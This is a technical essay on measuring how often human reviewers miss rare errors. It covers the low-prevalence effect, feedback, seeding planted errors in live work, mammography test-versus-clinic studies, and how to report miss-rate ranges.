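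The order of the two conditions also mattered. People who had feedback first kept their strict threshold after the feedback stopped, and in the experiment with shapes this was enough to prevent the reversal. This agrees with what Wolfe found for skin lesions.

Most studies outside such simple judgements have found a weaker low-prevalence effect or none, but not a reversal. Caruso and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Papesh and colleagues (2018) and a study of road hazards by Song and Wolfe. In both, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. This is consistent with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which found larger threshold shifts with feedback.

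Prevalence can affect people even without feedback, though. In the experiment where students missed 51% of the blasts, they had no feedback after the practice blocks, but the experimenters told them the prevalence before each block, and misses still rose as blasts became rarer. People searching for letters without feedback also responded to prevalence, probably because a T is unmistakable once found, so they could keep a rough count. People judging whether a dot is blue, or whether two photographs show the same face, can't check themselves in this way.

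Reviewers therefore need some way to learn that targets are rare, and feedback is one of several. A proofreader can learn this by counting typos, but a lawyer deciding whether clauses are unfair has much less information and might become more lenient as unfair clauses become rarer.

### Work without immediate feedback

A curve measured with feedback may therefore over-correct for a reviewer who never hears about mistakes. At 2% prevalence, the slopes from image search predict a miss rate of 36% to 49%, but a reviewer with no way to notice that errors were rare might still miss about 20%.

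The mammography study in a working clinic gives a reason not to rely on this. The radiologists there missed far more cancers in live work than in the laboratory, even though they had no immediate feedback on their misses. They had other ways to learn that cancer is rare, starting with their training, though that may not be why they missed more.

In ordinary work, reviewers also often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. An editor checks the flags, so the manager's reviewer can learn of all 196 false alarms in 10,000 documents, but learns of a missed error only when a customer complains. Wolfe points out that airport screeners are in much the same position. Practically every mistake the reviewer hears about is therefore a reason to flag less, whereas with full feedback a noticeable share of the mistakes would be misses.

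One-sided feedback could therefore make reviewers stricter than full laboratory feedback does, and a laboratory curve would then correct too little. Lyu and colleagues listed delayed and incomplete feedback among the things still to be tested. Until those tests are done, the best course is to give reviewers the same feedback in the test as in ordinary work. If an editor normally overrules false alarms within a day, the tester should too, and should say nothing about misses.

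### Checking for carry-over

The effect depends heavily on how many errors are planted. Planting fifty typos in 25,000 documents should have little effect if most of the natural errors are typos too. But planting an error in every tenth document raises prevalence from 2% to about 12%. A measured miss rate of 40% would then correspond to a miss rate between 49% and 56% without planting.

The manager can check whether planting errors changes how the reviewer handles real documents by comparing a long period before any planting with the period during it. Alternating planted and unplanted weeks would be a weaker design because Wolfe's results suggest that one week's effects could last into the next, at least if the reviewer gets feedback on the planted errors.

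A change in the reviewer's threshold is easier to detect from false alarms than from the number of natural errors caught. If planting errors lowered the threshold by 0.1, a 40% miss rate would fall to about 36%. In 25,000 documents, false alarms would rise from about 490 to 620, an increase of four times the standard error of the difference. The number of natural errors caught would rise only from 300 to about 320, which could easily happen by chance.

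Planting may still have done harm even if the false-alarm rate stays steady. In the letter searches, probes raised the hit rate by several points without changing the false-alarm rate, because people had become better at looking in the right places. The manager could detect that kind of carry-over only from the natural catches, and would need many more documents, or several reviewers, to do so.

Some managers will want the carry-over because it catches real errors. Epping and colleagues suggest using one set of planted items to measure performance and another to improve it. The measurement set matches the prevalence of ordinary work. The other set comes with feedback, at whatever prevalence gives the best balance of misses and false alarms. Measured performance then includes the effect of the feedback set, so the result holds for as long as reviewers keep receiving those items.

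## How much error each approach leaves

Breast screening provides the most direct checks on whether test results predict performance in ordinary work. Several teams have compared radiologists' results on enriched test sets with the clinical results of the same radiologists, or of others who read the same images.

### Test sets against clinical practice

Rutter (2000), in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, describes a study at a US health maintenance organisation, whose 27 mammographers read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. She and Stephen Taplin compared the results with the same doctors' screening records for 1990 to 1994. Their statistical model implies an average miss rate of about 18% in the test and 10% in the clinic, with false-alarm rates of about 15% and 11%. The test therefore overstated the miss rate, even though cancer was about 33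 times as common in the test as in the clinic.

The item mix probably explains much of this. Rutter and Taplin included extra films that the original readers had gotten wrong, and those readers had caught only 67% of the cancers in the set. In the clinic, the final assessments could also use magnified views and ultrasound.

Correcting for prevalence would have made the test result worse. The straight-line formula, anchored to the clinical false-alarm rate, raises the 18% miss rate to 22–24%. The slopes from the image-search experiments raise the 18% to 33–45%.

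Clinical records are imperfect too, because a tumour that became visible only after the mammogram counts as a miss if someone diagnoses it within the follow-up period (two years here).

Comparing the same images in both settings removes the difference in item mix. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, had 83 radiologists each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. Each set contained 15 or 30 cancers. Average miss rates ranged from 17% to 28% in the tests and from 17% to 27% in the clinic, where mostly different doctors had read the same mammograms.

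This may not show that prevalence makes no difference, because the test images were digitised films viewed on personal computers, and the lower quality may have hidden some cancers. The false-alarm rates suggest another problem. They were 38% to 53% in the clinic and 31% to 38% in the tests, but the participants flagged only about 9% of healthy women in everyday practice. The sets must have contained many women whom a clinic had recalled unnecessarily. Some of those recalls would have been chance errors that a second reader wouldn't repeat, so the false-alarm rate could fall in the test without any change in threshold.

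In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) asked ten expert readers in an Australian screening service to reread 200 of their own past cases. Each set was meant to include ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed but a colleague had found. The median hit rate was higher in the test and the false-alarm rate changed little, though neither difference was statistically significant.

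The choice of cases could explain the rise in hits. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of catching each of the 20 cancers. They should catch about 16 on a second reading, even though the cases were chosen so that exactly ten had been caught in the clinic. Five other readers, given one of these sets in a laboratory, caught a median of 70% of its cancers. The study therefore can't show how much prevalence changed the miss rate.

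Another rereading experiment, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), found a difference in the opposite direction. In the laboratory, nine radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others that none of them had seen. They performed significantly better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues point out that computer-aided diagnosis was available only in the clinic.

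The comparisons that give usable miss rates disagree about direction:

| Comparison | Same images? | Miss rate in the test | Miss rate in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter | No | 18% | 10% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, same images | Yes | 17% to 28% | 17% to 27% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, readers' own records | No | 31% | 13% |
| Evans and colleagues | Yes | 12% | 30% |

The 31% also counts women without cancer whom an expert panel thought a reader should recall, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 13%. Only the study by Evans and colleagues shows the low-prevalence effect clearly. It had the largest difference in prevalence among the studies that used the same images, and it planted its cancers in live work instead of selecting cases by the same readers' earlier performance. This makes it the best evidence on prevalence, though it covered only 50 cancers. The other studies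 suggest that differences in material and equipment can have a larger effect than prevalence.

### Agreement on rankings

When Miglioretti and colleagues combined all five test sets, they found almost no sign that the test identified the better reviewers, which it could have done even with the wrong miss rate. The rank correlation between hit rates in the test and in practice was 0.15, and could plausibly have been zero. It was 0.46 for the two sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero for the sets with 30.

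These results suggest that a test predicts rankings better when its prevalence is closer to the clinic's. But only 26 radiologists with enough clinical cancers had read the 30-cancer sets, and one of those sets gave a correlation of −0.51. Chance probably had a large influence, since the best radiologists in the test are unlikely to have been the worst in practice.

Rutter found a correlation of about −0.03 between accuracy in the two settings, with a 95% credible interval from −0.48 to 0.45. Other studies that Miglioretti and colleagues cite found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 for some measures and none for others.

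With so few cancers per radiologist, even a perfect relationship between test and clinical hit rates would look weak. Suppose that each radiologist's true hit rate is the same in both settings, and that these rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across radiologists. With 15 cancers in the test and 26 in each clinical record, about the average for the first four sets, sampling error alone would reduce the correlation to a little under 0.5. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that a test measures the wrong thing, though it is a good reason not to rank people on only 15 cases.

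Soh and colleagues measured how well each reader's ratings of individual cases agreed between the clinic and the test. Their statistic, Kendall's W, was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had earlier mammograms for comparison and 0.69 when they didn't. For two readings, W = (1 + r) / 2, where r is the average rank correlation, so 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.44. When people read one set twice under identical conditions, W was 0.77, or a correlation of 0.54. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic was therefore ordinary inconsistency. But even good agreement on which cases look suspicious doesn't show what threshold readers use, so it doesn't establish the miss rate.

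### One audit, several answers

None of these studies compares all the corrections on the same reviewer, but a worked example can. Suppose the manager's reviewer misses 20% of errors in a test of 100 flawed and 100 clean items (50% prevalence), and the true miss rate in ordinary work, at 2% prevalence, is 40%. As before, false alarms fall from 10% in the test to 2% at work. The table gives each estimate's error in percentage points, with a minus sign if the estimate is too low.

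| Approach | Estimate | Error if the truth is 40% | Error if the truth is 50% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | −20 | −30 | 4 |
| Live false alarms, s = 1 | 47% | +7 | −3 | 9 |
| Live false alarms, s = 0.6 | 35% | −5 | −15 | 7 |
| Half the ideal shift, s = 1 | 53% | +13 | +3 | 9 |
| Full ideal shift, s = 1 | 84% | +44 | +34 | 7 |
| Shallowest slope from image search | 36% | −4 | −14 | 5 |
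| Steepest slope from image search | 49% | +9 | −1 | 6 |

The best correction depends on the true miss rate, which the manager doesn't know. With live false alarms as the anchor, assuming a slope of 0.6 is better if the true rate is 40%, and assuming equal variance is much better if it is 50%. The two are equally far off at 41%. The full ideal shift does badly at both 40% and 50%, and it beats half the shift only if the true rate is above about 68%.

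Making no correction can occasionally be best. If the true miss rate were below about 33%, the uncorrected 20% would be closer to it than the equal-variance estimate. A reviewer who has no way to notice that errors are rare might have a true miss rate that low, but their false alarm rate would then probably not fall from 10% to 2%, unless the clean items in the test were unusual.

The anchor's errors in the example are fairly small compared with those in real data. With a slope of 0.6, the anchor was 15 points too low for the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study. For VIPER's mammograms, it was 14 points too high with digital images and one point too low with film.

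The 4,000-item test at several prevalence levels leaves a standard error of about 6 points, and no systematic error if the curve stays straight.

### Planting more errors, or fewer

Planting many errors in live work lowers the measured miss rate, and planting few leaves it imprecise. We can combine the two problems into a root-mean-square error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

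total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The next table assumes 10,000 ordinary items at 2% prevalence and a true miss rate of 40%. The bias is calculated from the steepest slope in the image-search experiments, where z(H) falls by 0.48 for each tenfold drop in the odds of a target.

| Planted errors | Prevalence with planting | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2% | −0.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
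| 50 | 2.5% | −1.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3% | −3.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 4% | −5.6 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 6% | −8.8 | 2.3 | 9.1 |

Planting around 100 errors is best, and anything from 50 to 200 is nearly as good. The cautious rule of keeping planted errors to a tenth of the natural ones would allow only 20 here, which gives too little precision if the manager can wait for only 10,000 items. Waiting for 25,000 items helps more, because the manager could then plant 250 errors at the same 3% prevalence and reduce the total error to 4.5 points.

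By the same measure, anchoring to live false alarms leaves a total error of about 8 points with a slope of 0.6 and 11 with equal variance. If the true miss rate is 50%, the error is about 16 points with a slope of 0.6 and 9 with equal variance, while seeding 100 errors live still leaves about 6. Live seeding is safer mainly because its accuracy depends so little on which model of the reviewer is right.

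The manager could also plant 200 errors and then correct for the bias. If the true slope lies between the shallowest and the steepest, using a slope midway between them would leave a bias of at most about one point and a total error below 4 points. But if planting doesn't change the reviewer at all, the correction would turn a correct 40% into about 45%. These figures apply only if the planted errors come in roughly the natural proportions.

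### What each approach depends on

| Approach | Main assumption | Error if the assumption fails | Cost | A check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the test result unchanged | Rarity doesn't change the reviewer | Usually too low | One test | See whether live false alarms are much rarer than in the test |
| Predict the threshold from prevalence | The reviewer makes a known share of the ideal shift | Too high if they shift less, too low if more | One test and an estimate of natural prevalence | Compare predicted and live false alarms |
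| Anchor to live false alarms | The ROC curve stays the same, with a known slope | Too low if detection gets worse at work; either way if the slope is wrong | One test and a check of the live flags | Time the reviewer on clean documents, and plant a few errors in live work |
| Report only the ROC curve | The curve stays the same | Overstates detection if it gets worse at work | Confidence ratings | Measure the curve again at a much lower prevalence |
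| Extend from several levels | The trend continues below the lowest level | Too high if the curve flattens, too low if it steepens | Thousands of test items | Predict the lowest tested level from the others |
| Plant errors in live work | Planting doesn't change the reviewer | Usually too low | A long wait, and removal of every planted error | Compare false alarms and natural catches before and during planting |
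| Combine a large test with live errors | Every type has the same offset | Either way | A test and at least 50 live errors | Plant two types that are likely to differ |

Some of these checks are expensive. A manager who can't afford one should treat the assumption it would test as a source of error, even if nothing suggests that the assumption is wrong.

### Planted errors that are too easy

No correction for prevalence removes the bias that arises when planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of the errors planted in live work, and the evidence for natural errors is half a standard deviation weaker. Then z(H) falls from 0.25 to −0.25, and the true miss rate for natural errors is 60%. This 20-point error is as large as the error from ignoring prevalence.

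Baggage screening suggests a gap about half this size is realistic. Removing the implausible threat images at the European airport could raise the miss rate from 12% to 18%, a shift of 0.26 on the z scale. The same shift would raise the manager's 40% to 50%. The error can also go the other way, as the mammography test sets show, because testers sometimes choose unusually hard cases.

A second reviewer can help measure the gap. At least two people read every mammogram in the screening service, so Soh and colleagues could identify cancers that a reader had missed. The manager could likewise have a colleague independently read 5,000 documents that contain 100 natural errors and 100 planted ones. If the colleague finds 60 of each kind, the manager can calculate what share of each 60 the first reviewer also caught. Both shares will be too high, since two people tend to find the same easy errors,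 but a lower share for the natural errors would suggest that the planted ones were too easy. With these numbers, a difference of less than about 18 points could be due to chance, so the check would catch only a serious mismatch.

### Reporting a range

The best correction depends on facts the manager doesn't have, so a single corrected figure would look more certain than it is. It is better to calculate the miss rate under each plausible model and report the lowest and highest results.

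For the manager's reviewer, the live false-alarm rate rules out the full ideal shift and removes the need to guess at a smaller one. Using that rate with slopes from 0.5 to 1 gives miss rates from 32% to 47%, and the slopes from image search give 36% to 49%. The range across models is therefore 32% to 49%.

Sampling error widens the range of estimates. With 100 flawed and 100 clean items in the test, the 95% interval for the lowest estimate starts at 22%, and the highest upper end of any interval is 64%. Testing 400 of each would narrow the range to between 27% and 56%. An even larger test would narrow it little further, because it can't reduce the difference between the models' estimates.

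The manager should give both ranges, since they call for different remedies, and state the assumptions behind them. The summary could read: "The reviewer missed 20 of 100 planted errors in a test where half the documents contained an error. In ordinary work, where about 2% of documents contain one, we estimate a miss rate of 32% to 49%, or 22% to 64% including sampling error. This assumes that natural errors are as hard to find as planted ones, and that the reviewer reads as thoroughly at work as in the test."

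The range across models isn't a confidence interval, and its midpoint isn't necessarily the best estimate. The models share assumptions and much of their evidence, so their agreement on a value doesn't make it more likely. A reviewer who skips half of each document could miss 60% of the errors, well above the range across models. If the reviewer reads noticeably faster at work than in the seeded test, the manager should say that the upper end of the range may be too low.

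A wide range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If 10,000 documents contain 200 errors, miss rates from 32% to 49% leave 64 to 98 errors. The manager can't promise at most one error in 250 documents under any of these models, because that allows only 40 errors. A promise of at most one in 125 allows 80, which is inside the range, so better measurement could change the decision.

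Planting 100 errors in live work would then be worthwhile. If the reviewer missed 37 of them, the estimated miss rate, corrected for the planting, would be 39% to 40%, with a 95% range of about 30% to 50%. That would leave between 60 and 100 errors, a range still too wide to guarantee the promise. The manager would have to plant more errors over a longer period, add a second reviewer or promise less.
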